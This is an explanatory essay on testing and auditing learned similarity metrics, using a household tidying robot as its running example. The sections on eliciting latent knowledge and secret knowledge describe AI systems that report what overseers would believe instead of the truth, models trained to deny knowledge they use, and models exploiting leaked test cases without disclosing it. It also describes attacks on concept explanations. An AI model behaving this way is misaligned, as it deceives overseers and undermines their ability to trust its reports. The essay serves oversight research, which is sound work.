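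Candidate metrics can also make the same mistakes. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte note that an image may fool two models in the same way, and a search for disagreement will then miss it. Suppose two metrics each answer 5% of two-choice questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 2.8%, so the second metric is a much weaker check on the first. The owners can estimate the correlation from questions they have already settled.

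They can also choose candidates that are less likely to fail together. Three versions trained on the same photographs will probably all miss a box that the camera barely shows. A metric that works from an inventory of the house, recording what was moved, broken or thrown out, would fail in other ways. If it disagrees with the others about the letters, that disagreement is worth asking about.

### The best candidate may still be wrong

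Wang and Simoncelli say their competition can refute a metric but can't prove one correct, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary testing. A metric's score on a controversial set also doesn't show how often it agrees with people in general. The pairs are chosen to make the candidates fail in different ways, so a metric that matches people on 60% of them might match people on 70% of random comparisons, or on 90%. Golan, Guo and colleagues likewise use such scores to compare models, not to measure how good each one is.

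The recovery rate has a similar limit, because these simulations always include the right metric among the candidates, and in practice it may be missing. Avitan and Golan describe earlier work in which researchers removed the true network from the candidates, and one widely used measure then had trouble identifying even a network of the same general type. The owners can simulate this case too by leaving out the version that produced the answers and seeing which one wins.

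The metric that wins the comparison also has to pass the tests that don't depend on its rivals. If it assigns throwing out the letters a distance of 3, the robot will throw them out, even if every rival metric assigned a distance of 2.

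## Questioning the metric about what it responds to

Suppose the owners' chosen version gives the loss of the letters a distance of 4.4, so the robot leaves them alone. The owners still don't know why the distance is 4.4. The network could be responding to the papers, to the box, or to the pale patch of floor that the box had covered. If it is responding to the patch, a new rug could hide the patch, and the robot might then throw the letters out. *Interrogation* means testing a metric, or the model that contains it, to find out what its outputs depend on. The owners can change one thing in the room and see how the distance changes, check whether several distances are consistent with each other, trace one distance back to parts of the photographs, or ask the model to explain a distance in words.

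### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled edit alters one feature of the room and keeps everything else the same, so any effect on the distance comes from that feature. The owners should write down what they expect before they see the result. Here are invented results for eight comparisons with the original living room:

| Edit | Expected distance | Metric's distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (a second photograph) | 0 | 0.2 |
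| Daylight replaced by lamplight | Close to 0 | 2.6 |
| Chair moved 10 cm | Small | 0.5 |
| Chair moved 1 m | Larger than for 10 cm | 1.9 |
| Vase moved along its shelf | Small | 1.7 |
| Vase broken where it stands | Above 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Box of letters gone | Above 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Identical box of newspapers gone | Far below the letters | 4.3 |

The first row shows that a difference of 0.2 can arise by accident. The metric responds to the chair as it should. Lamplight alone uses more than half of the robot's allowance of 4.1, so on a dark afternoon the robot might refuse tidying it would do at noon. The metric also gives a broken vase a smaller distance than a moved one, which suggests that it responds to where things are and hardly at all to whether they are intact.

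In the last row, the two boxes differ by only 0.1, so the metric seems to respond to the box and not to what is in it. Although the other rows for the letters look like a success, letters in a carrier bag might get no protection.

Single edits can miss faults that appear only when certain features occur together. If the owners remove the letters again with the lamp on in both photographs, the distance might be 3.7, and then the earlier result holds only when the lamp is off. Twenty features need 20 single edits, but they form 190 pairs and over a million combinations, so the owners can test only the combinations they have reason to suspect.

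An edit can test a model even when nobody knows the right answer, as long as people know which way the answer should move. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. They also made ten altered versions of each suspect's criminal record, some better and some worse. People may disagree about who should get bail, but a worse record should never help. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but changed its decision on a worse one.

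The owners should also try changing how pictures are processed before they reach the metric. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* with a system that inspects factory products and calls one defective if its picture is far from pictures of sound ones. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had been relying on very fine detail that the better method smooths away.

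Controlled edits reveal a wrong response only to features that somebody thought of, so they miss others, such as the patch of floor. The metric may also respond to traces that editing software leaves in the picture, so the owners should repeat a few of the edits with real furniture.

### Answers that have to fit together

A consistency check can expose a mistake without a correct answer to any single question. Fluri and colleagues state it as a rule with two parts, both of which people can verify. If the inputs x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation P, then the true answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in some relation Q, whatever those answers are:

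P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

If a model's own answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the check does not show which.

Fluri and colleagues had in mind models that outperform people, and tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position makes no difference to who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Among 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. That is about 180 positions where an amateur can see that a superhuman engine has gone badly wrong. (An automated search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.)

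For a similarity metric, the inputs are pairs of items. The owners' list of predictions already contains two suitable rules, the one about changes in the daylight or camera position and the one about throwing out two keepsakes. They could add two more:

- Photographing both states of a room from another corner leaves their distance about the same, as long as the change is equally visible from there.
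- Two plans that do the same things in a different order, and leave the same room, get the same distance.

The metric axioms are less useful as rules of this kind. Straight-line distance between embeddings obeys symmetry and the triangle inequality whatever the network has learned, so passing those checks is no evidence that it learned anything. If the metric has some other form and fails them, the failure is an error only if the intended metric obeys the axioms. People's own similarity judgments sometimes violate them. The owners, for example, would mind losing the letters more than getting them back, which breaks symmetry. The triangle inequality can also fail for a good reason, since room A may resemble B in its layout and B may resemble C in its contents, while A and C have nothing in common. When it fails, the owners should ask whether the metric compared all three pairs in the same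 respect. If it was supposed to, they have probably found a fault.

Consistency checks miss any error that is consistent. A metric that measures only how visible a change is could satisfy all four rules and still let the robot throw out the letters. A metric can also pass a check because it was trained to. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question about the future together with its opposite, serious conflicts between the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. But conflicts between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities, did not decrease. The manufacturer may well train the metric to obey some rules, so the owners should withhold others for testing.

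Checks also find more when they target what a model relies on. In a classifier of human rights cases, rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the verdict, but rewording the fact the model attended to most reversed half of its no-violation verdicts. To target a check like this, the owners need a way to see what a score depends on.

### Tracing a score back to the photographs

Most methods for explaining image models were designed for classifiers, and they highlight the parts of a picture that led the model to label it "cat", for example. A similarity score depends on two pictures. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues point out that replacing one picture can change which parts of the other matter. One of their methods covers regions of one picture and measures how far the similarity falls. They also tried covering regions of both pictures, which can give conflicting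 results. If two jackets match because both have an unusual button, covering one button lowers the similarity, but covering both may leave it high.

A highlighted region can also be uninformative. If a necklace matches a ring because both are golden, the user learns little from seeing the whole necklace highlighted. Plummer and colleagues therefore add a word from a fixed list, such as "golden". They choose it partly by how well the area where that attribute appears overlaps with the highlighted region. Attributes that appear in the same place, such as gold and a round shape, are hard to separate by overlap alone.

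*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced a method called BiLRP that divides a similarity score among *pairs* of parts, one from each photograph. The arithmetic is easiest to see if each embedding is just the sum of a contribution from each part. Suppose the robot's camera prints a date stamp in the corner of every photograph. In the first photograph, the room contributes (0.6, 0) to the embedding and the stamp contributes (0.2, 0.6). In the second, the room contributes (0.4, 0.2) and the stamp (0.2, 0.6) again. The embeddings are then (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and their similarity, the dot product, is 0.96. Multiplying out the sums shows where it comes from:

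| | Room, second photograph | Stamp, second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Room, first photograph | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Stamp, first photograph | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Only a quarter of the similarity comes from comparing the room with the room. The largest share comes from the date stamp.

A real network's score is not a simple sum of its parts, so BiLRP works backwards from the score through the layers, dividing the contribution of each pair of neurons among pairs in the layer below. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes this as a linear approximation around the given input, so the result may mislead where the approximation is poor.

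BiLRP explains similarity, but the robot's owners want to know about a difference. If the box of letters contributes nothing to the similarity, the network may not respond to the box at all, or it may respond to the box but have nothing similar to match it with in the second photograph. The owners can distinguish these cases by comparing the first photograph with itself. If the network responds to the box, the match between the box and itself should contribute to the similarity.

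In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to look for similarity that was right for the wrong reason. PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, correctly treated X-rays of different Covid patients as similar, but the similarity came from printed annotations on the images. A classifier built on its embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but among the X-rays that came from a mixture of sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without Covid.

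General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the picture. Three models matched pictures of fish by the people in them and hardly responded to the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested these explanations by changing the pictures. Adding the logo to every picture in a truck-recognition test lowered the accuracy of a classifier using CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they kept only fish pictures that contained people and rebalanced the categories, the accuracy of two other models fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and from 83.1% to 75.6%. These drops confirm that the highlighted cues mattered, which highlighting alone can't do. They are modest, so the irrelevant cues were only part of what the classifiers used.

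Attribution is good at showing when a score depends on the wrong part of the picture, including parts nobody would have thought to edit, but it is worse at showing what the network detects in the right part. If attribution highlights the box, the owners still can't tell whether the metric is responding to a box or to their letters.

### Metrics built from readable concepts

Another approach is to build the metric from parts that people can read. *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?* (Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues, April 2026) presents such a metric for pictures of clothing. The metric, CSIM, describes an image model's embedding of each picture as a combination of learned concepts, such as stripes or long sleeves. It then compares how strongly each concept is present in the two pictures. The main tests used 1,000 concepts.

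Roberts and colleagues tested CSIM by making controlled edits to pictures. Identical pictures score 1. Mirroring a picture gave 0.995 and replacing it with plain white gave 0.069, both as intended. But removing all the colour gave 0.997 and inverting the colours gave 0.956, although the researchers had counted both as serious changes. They attribute this to the underlying embedding. A readable metric can only include concepts that its embedding captures, so its list of concepts may look complete while leaving out something as obvious as colour.

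Users can also change the weights of the concepts. When Roberts and colleagues set the weights of the relevant concepts to zero, the average similarity of striped and plain garments rose from 0.55 to 0.72. When they kept only those concepts, it fell to 0.40. For V-necks and crew necks, zeroing the neckline concepts barely changed the average similarity (0.63 to 0.64), probably because other features such as patterns dominated the comparison. They have not yet tested with users whether CSIM matches human judgment.

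Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, started from human judgments instead. They chose 20 facial features that psychologists had found important, such as eye size and jaw width. In 480 triplets of faces, they asked people which of two edited faces was more like the original, either overall or in one feature. AlignFace estimates how much two faces differ in each feature and combines the estimates as

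distance = σ(β + f₁(c₁) + … + f₂₀(c₂₀))

Here cᵢ is the difference in feature i, β is a constant, and σ maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. Each fᵢ is a learned curve that never falls, so a bigger difference in one feature can't make two faces count as more alike. Anyone can plot the 20 curves and look for one that seems wrong.

AlignFace agreed with people's overall choices 87.0% of the time. Huang and colleagues had excluded questions on which people split between 30–70 and 70–30, so the remaining ones were easier than average. Replacing the 20 curves with an ordinary small network left agreement about the same, but the network had learned to rate two faces as more alike the more their cheek shapes differed. The agreement score didn't show this, but the curves made it easy to see.

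A metric can become less accurate on individual features even when its accuracy on overall similarity holds steady. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. Agreement on overall similarity stayed at 81.3%, the same as within a collection, but average agreement on single features fell from 78.3% to 73.2%. If the robot's metric had readable parts such as "moved", "broken" and "thrown out", the owners would have to check each part against their own judgments, and check it again in every new room. The parts also wouldn't cover a quality that nobody had listed, such as being irreplaceable.

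Concept-based explanations can be manipulated. Researchers commonly find the direction in a network's embedding that stands for a concept such as "striped" by collecting striped pictures and other pictures and fitting a boundary between the two groups. This direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is called a *concept activation vector*. Plummer and colleagues use such vectors to help choose their explanatory words. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that the vector can depend strongly on the "other" pictures, which researchers choose rather arbitrarily, and that a simple attack can exploit this dependence.

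*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) instead altered the pictures that define the concept, which made concepts such as "corgi" seem more important even though the classifier stayed the same. Random noise in the pictures also changed the results, so an explanation can be wrong without anyone attacking it.

CSIM learns its concepts without labelled examples, so these attacks do not apply to it directly. But a person still has to decide what each concept means, and can get it wrong. The owners should repeat any concept-based explanation with different example pictures, and believe only the findings that stay the same and that a controlled edit confirms.

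### Asking for a reason in words

It would be easier to ask the robot why it rates two rooms as similar. Its metric only returns a number, so a language model has to provide the answer. A separate model given the two photographs would explain its own comparison, not the metric's, so the owners need a model that can read the internal state of the robot's network.

Questioning the metric is most necessary when the photographs leave out what matters. If a plan puts the letters in the recycling and the empty box back on its shelf, the final photograph is almost identical to the original, so any reasonable distance between the two is close to zero. But the network that predicted the outcome may well have represented where the letters went, if only to predict a fuller recycling bin.

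Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) analysed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Some plans tamper with the camera. The prediction model must represent the tampering in some form, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show. The researchers want to train a *reporter*, an added part that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

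People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. Two very different reporters do equally well on those questions:

- The *direct translator* finds what the prediction model represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers when people can tell what happened. They differ when people can't tell, which is exactly when the owners want a reporter. For the plan with the empty box, the direct translator answers that the letters are gone, while the human simulator answers that they are on the shelf. If the people who supply the training answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

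Christiano and colleagues went through a series of remedies and looked for a conceivable case in which each would fail:

| Remedy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone tamper on purpose and supply the true answers | An observer would get these cases wrong, and so would a copy of the observer | The reporter simulates a much more careful observer, who still misses what no person understands |
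| Use AI assistants to extend what people understand | People can then answer harder questions | The prediction model may learn things more cheaply than assistants can explain them |
| Have people adopt the model of the world that predicts best | They would share the system's knowledge | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person requires a whole model of human beliefs | Translating from a huge prediction model may be more complicated still |
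| Penalise slow reporters | Translation can reuse work that the prediction model has already done | Simulating a person may be quick on the training questions |
| Penalise reporters that rely on the final predicted footage | A translator can read earlier stages of the computation | What people will believe may be clear before what will happen is |
| Penalise reporters that also work with other prediction models | A translation fits only one model | A human simulator can include a check for that one model and give nonsense with any other |
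| Penalise answers that conflict across cases | A human simulator treats each case separately | The reporter can learn to look consistent |

In the counterexample about footage, a robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out, and starts by rigging the camera. At that moment it is already clear that nobody will believe a theft happened, even though the robber may not go through with it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can then answer "not stolen" without working out whether the theft will happen.

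The robot's owners could try the remedy in the last row as a test. They would ask about two plans that both throw out the letters, one leaving the box open and the other leaving it closed. If the reporter mentions the loss only when the box is open, it is probably simulating what they would see. This would catch a simple human simulator, but not one that had learned to keep its answers consistent.

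In this method, one conceivable failure is enough to reject a remedy, so the counterexamples don't show that the remedies would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues considered their case against consistency penalties far from conclusive.

### The state of the problem in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved part of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it reports what the system itself considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in some situation outside it. A training method that has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training may then produce one that reports what the evaluator would believe. Perfect feedback on behaviour therefore cannot guarantee honesty.

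The title overstates the theorem, which shows only that such training may fail, not how often it would. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that favour honest systems in other ways, such as by examining their internal workings. A second theorem is more worrying for the robot's owners. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, such as overlooking closed boxes, then every system that performs optimally under all conditions reports the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own. Both theorems assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they don't cover a system that has no concept of a diamond.

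In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose telling the model during training how good its evaluator is. They had a language model judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied, and a label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. Six of the nine training runs worked well.

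In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. The model scored 64.8% on even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels. It had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

These results are encouraging, but the addition task is much easier than the case that Christiano and colleagues worry about, where nobody can check the answer. The researchers could check every sum. For part of the range of rewards, rejecting a wrong answer also earned a higher reward than agreeing with it, so the model had already been trained to answer strict evaluators honestly.

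ARC now focuses on explaining how networks compute their outputs. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, describes a plan to find out why a model behaves well in training and use that explanation to predict in what situations it will stop behaving well. Such an explanation might reveal that a model tells the truth only when it appears to be in training. The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

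A model's answers in words can leave out information it uses. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to apply a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it. Because the researchers trained the denial deliberately, this shows only that such a mismatch is possible. The paper also describes 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who documented models exploiting information left in by accident, such as leaked test cases for a programming problem, without disclosing it. Explanations can therefore omit the deciding factor even when nobody set out to hide it, though these cases don't show how often that happens.

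Even so, the knowledge is often present in the model. Harris and colleagues cite studies in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and others in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading.

A verbal answer can reveal a fault that the owners would not have thought to test for, such as a response to the date stamp. But the answer can be incomplete, and it can be most convincing when it repeats what the owners already believe. They should treat it as a suggestion for the next controlled edit. If the reporter's answer is that the two rooms are alike because the letters are still in their box, the owners can empty the box, close the lid and ask again.

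## Having people check the metric while it is in use

The owners can test the metric only on changes that somebody thought of. Once the robot is in daily use, it will encounter new furniture, visitors and kinds of clutter, and some of its mistakes will be found only if people keep checking. Much of the research on this kind of checking concerns fairness between individuals, where software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, and a distance between applicants determines which of them count as alike.

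### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a fair system treats similar people similarly. Their system may use chance, so it gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x), one for each possible outcome. For every two people x and y, it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between the two people for the task, and D is the distance between their probabilities. If the only outcomes are yes and no, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A system that gives everybody the same chance always meets this condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful system that meets it.

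The condition is easy to check once somebody supplies the metric d, but nobody can write d down. Dwork and colleagues called access to the metric one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expected a regulator to impose one, or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and the public to discuss and refine it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with three people applying for two jobs. The first has a bachelor's degree and the second a master's, and both have a year of experience. Somebody has to decide whether the first applicant is more similar to the second than to the third, and by how much. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues still knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks when they wrote *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020).

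A panel of experts could score a small sample of pairs, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests. But the paper also notes that no sample can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

### A metric that never overstates a distance

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, noticed that only overstated distances endanger the condition. If two applicants are really 0.1 apart and the metric gives 0.3, the system may treat them too differently. If it gives 0.05, the system has to treat them more alike than necessary, which may cost accuracy but is still fair by this definition. Ilvento therefore builds a *submetric*, a distance function d′ that satisfies, for every pair,

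d′(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) + α

where α is a small permitted error. The method relies on a judge who can answer triplet comparisons easily and can also, with much more effort, put a number on a distance. It works as follows:

1. Choose one person, r, as a reference point.
2. Sort everyone else by distance from r, using triplet comparisons.
3. Ask the judge for the distance from r to the first and the last person in the sorted list.
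4. If those distances differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat step 3 for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the smaller distance.
5. Let d′(x, y) be the difference between x's distance from r and y's.

Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 triplet comparisons. The number of hard questions grows only as 1/α or the logarithm of the number of people, whichever is larger. With α at 0.05, that is on the order of 20 questions, ignoring constant factors.

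The guarantee comes from the triangle inequality. If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.2 apart, so 0.2 can't overstate their distance. It may seriously understate it, because they could be as much as 0.8 apart. To reduce this error, Ilvento uses several reference points and takes the largest of the resulting distances. If one reference point is within γ of x or y, the result is too small by at most 2γ, apart from the rounding in step 4.

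The robot needs the opposite guarantee, because an understated distance would let it throw out the letters. The owners can adapt the method by using the room as they left it as the reference point. Since the robot compares every other room with that one, the sorted list already contains the distances it needs. In step 4, they would assign each stretch of the list the larger distance instead of the smaller one.

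This still depends on an unusually good judge. Ilvento assumes one judge, or several who always agree, whose opinions don't change and whose answers are consistent with one another. In a relaxed version, the judge may answer "too close to call" and may give slightly wrong distances, but the metric then has larger errors. To cover people the judge has never seen, Ilvento also assumes that a program can learn from examples to tell whether a new person is within a given distance of r. The robot would rely on that assumption for every new object in the house.

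Mukherjee and colleagues describe two methods, one of which tolerates noisier judges. In that method, judges say only whether two people are comparable, and the probability of a yes is modeled as 2/(1 + e^d), where d is a weighted squared distance between the two people. The probability is 100% when d is 0, 54% when d is 1 and 24% when d is 2. The other method learns from whole groups of people who should count as alike. It learns more from each judgment, but it goes wrong if the groups mix people who differ in ways that matter, so they recommend it only where judges can supply consistent groups.

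### Asking only for objections

People may find it easier to object to a decision than to describe a distance. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot put a number on it. After each round of decisions, the regulator points out every pair of people whom the system treated too differently, and the system adjusts. If the true distance is a weighted straight-line distance, then for any chosen size, the number of violations larger than that size stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs.

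Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, assume less about the auditor. Their auditor names one unfairly treated pair per round, and the distance behind the auditor's objections can have almost any form, even one that breaks the triangle inequality or changes from one round to the next. In exchange, the limit on violations is weaker and grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that allows 100 rounds with a violation in the first 10,000 and 1,000 in the first million, so the share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

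Both results assume that somebody examines every round and notices every violation. But the robot's owners won't inspect every plan, and they may not notice that the letters have gone.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, also do not learn a metric. They show people two individuals, A and B, and offer four answers: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. The system then minimizes errors while keeping violations of these constraints below a limit. A symmetric distance cannot express the two middle answers, because they are one-sided.

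### How far judges agree about defendants

Several of these researchers tested their ideas on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to learn a metric from people's judgments of 200 of these defendants.

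Wang and colleagues recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant rated every defendant's risk of reoffending within two years on a five-point scale, and said whether they would grant bail. The researchers treated two defendants as more alike the closer their ratings were. They fitted metrics to 140 defendants, tested the metrics on the other 60, and repeated this ten times with different splits.

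The learned metrics reproduced the order of these similarities clearly better than straight-line distance between the defendants' recorded features. In a second test, which used COMPAS's own scores in place of human ratings, straight-line distance got 31% to 40% of comparisons wrong, and the learned metric got 29% to 39% wrong. The advantage was at most five percentage points, about the size of the uncertainty Wang and colleagues report, although they call it a large margin.

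The study gives no overall measure of agreement between participants, but their bail decisions varied widely. On average, participants released 18.9% of the defendants they had rated "extremely likely" to reoffend. One participant released 76.5% of them, and others released none. Participants therefore applied different thresholds for release even though they used the same rating scale. The ratings also measure fairness only indirectly. Two defendants with the same rating count as alike even if the participant had quite different reasons for each rating. Participants also earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched who actually reoffended, which encouraged them to predict reoffending instead of judging what was fair.

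Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked about similarity directly. Ten annotators looked at 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, with race left off the profiles, and said whether a risk tool should treat the two people similarly. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.549 for the first group and 0.512 for the second. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

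Shah then asked 60 other people how large a gap they would accept between two similar defendants' risk scores. Thirty Black respondents each judged 200 pairs of African-American defendants, and thirty White respondents each judged 200 pairs of Caucasian defendants. Kappa fell to 0.40 and 0.43 in the two panels, which accepted 42% and 50% of the gaps. Two members of the same panel therefore gave the same answer about 71% of the time. The earlier formula for the noise ceiling implies that no rule could match an individual respondent on more than about 83% of pairs.

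The median respondent stopped accepting gaps at 0.039 in the first panel and 0.063 in the second. On a stricter measure, the difference between the panels could be due to chance, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 0.020 to 0.100 in one panel and from 0.035 to 0.178 in the other. So respondents differed from each other much more clearly than the panels did.

Jung and colleagues found similar variety among 43 undergraduates, who judged 50 COMPAS pairs each and together produced 1,432 constraints. Some students' constraints barely reduced the system's accuracy, while others' removed nearly all its advantage over guessing. When all the constraints were combined, the system could regain its full accuracy by violating about a quarter of them. The students had no personal stake in the decisions, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from their answers.

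### Choosing which decisions to check

Whoever runs a metric has to choose which decisions people will check, how often they will check them, and what happens when someone objects. For example, if a manufacturer has one robot in each of 500 households and each robot checks 20 plans a day, together they use the metric for 10,000 decisions a day. If five of those decisions are wrong, the error rate is one in 2,000.

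If the manufacturer has people check 100 randomly chosen decisions a day, they find 100 × 5/10,000 = 0.05 errors a day, or about one every 20 days. The metric makes 100 errors in that time, so 99 go unnoticed. Finding one error a day would take 2,000 checks a day. If a judge also wrongly objects to 2% of good decisions, there will be about 40 false alarms for each real error, so every objection needs a second opinion.

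A common way to do better is to check the least certain decisions, such as those about plans whose distances are close to the threshold of 4.1. Whether this helps depends on where the errors are. The table gives the average number of errors found per day with 100 checks.

| Where the five errors lie | 100 at random | 100 closest to the threshold | 80 closest, 20 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three are among the 100 closest | 0.05 | 3 | About 2.4 |
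| Spread evenly over all decisions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All far from the threshold | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the first row, checking the closest cases finds 60 times as many errors as random checking. In the second row it does no better than random checking, and in the third it finds none. The earlier example of a metric that gives a broken vase a distance of 1.2 is an error of the third kind. These errors are the most worrying because the robot carries out the resulting plans without pausing.

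Splitting the checks, as in the last column, keeps most of the gain in the first row and some chance of a discovery in the third. The closest cases are a hand-picked sample, so they can't show the overall error rate. In the first row, 3% of them are errors, compared with 0.05% of all decisions.

People can also choose cases to check by what is at stake. If 200 of the day's 10,000 plans throw something away, and all five errors are among them, 100 checks on those plans will find 2.5 errors a day on average, however small the distances are. This works only for dangers somebody has already recognised.

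Plans unlike any that people have judged are also worth checking. Tsepenekas, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, study a college that can compare applicants from similar backgrounds but needs experts to compare a privileged applicant with a disadvantaged one. The experts judge pairs drawn from a sample of each group. For a new pair, the method replaces each applicant with the most similar sampled applicant from the same group and uses the experts' answer for those two. Its error is at most the sum of the two applicants' distances from their replacements.

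Applicants who resemble hardly anyone in their own group have no good stand-in. Tsepenekas and colleagues prove that no method based on a finite sample can avoid errors on such applicants. The robot should likewise ask its owners about any plan that has no close precedent. It should not use the metric under test to find precedents, because a metric that ignores paper would match a plan to discard letters with a plan to discard nothing. Comparing lists of the objects involved would be safer.

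The checks should include plans the robot refused. Owners may notice that the letters have gone, but they will never notice that the robot wrongly refused to straighten a cushion. The right moment to check depends on whether anyone can undo the action. People can review a rearranged shelf the next day, but they have to approve throwing away papers before the rubbish collection. Alternatively, the robot could keep everything it discards in a box for a month. The random checks would still catch any particular error only 1% of the time, but the owners would have a month to notice that something is missing and get it back.

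### After an objection

Once a second judge has confirmed an objection, the robot should stop making plans of that kind until somebody has found the cause. The cause may be the metric, a threshold that is too high, or a wrong prediction of the plan's outcome. The manufacturer should then search the records for the same mistake in other houses, since for every reported error there are probably many that nobody saw.

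A repair can undo an earlier one. In Shah's example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The existing standard allows each person's score to differ from the next person's by at most 1/3. A new standard allows the first two people, and the last two, to differ by at most 1/6. Moving every score by 1/12 satisfies the new standard and gives 1/12, 1/4, 3/4 and 11/12, but the middle gap is now 1/2, which breaks the old standard. To satisfy both, at least one score has to move by at least 1/6, twice as far. The scores 1/6, 1/3, 2/3 and 5/6 do this.

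Shah proves that with n people and one new standard, keeping the old standard can multiply the necessary change by up to n/2, rounded down. The robot's manufacturer should therefore keep every confirmed objection as a permanent test and run all the tests after each repair.

A repair can also satisfy a numerical rule without changing anything that people care about. In another of Shah's experiments, a predictor of reoffending gave 22% of similar pairs scores that were further apart than the limits allowed. Shrinking every score to a tenth of its distance from 0.5 removed all the violations in the sample. But decisions based on whether a score is above 0.5 stayed the same, and the scores became less informative. After a repair, people should check the new decisions as well as the number of violations.

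### Who should choose the questions

The forum discussion of distance functions included a long exchange about who should lead the questioning. One participant thought that AI systems need much more information about what people want, and that highly interactive training could provide it. The participant said researchers avoid such training because it takes human labour, slows experiments and makes results hard to reproduce.

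Another participant proposed letting the system choose its own questions, which researchers call *active learning*. Researchers could develop the technique without human labour by having a computer answer competing systems' questions about secret functions, with a limited number of queries for each system. The first participant replied that interactive training involves more than this, because a human supervisor also watches the system, questions it and decides what feedback it needs. The second expected a sufficiently advanced system to be better than people at finding and fixing the weaknesses in its own models. The first thought it an open question whether such a system's concepts would match people's, since adversarial examples suggest that concepts can look alike but differ in unexpected ways.

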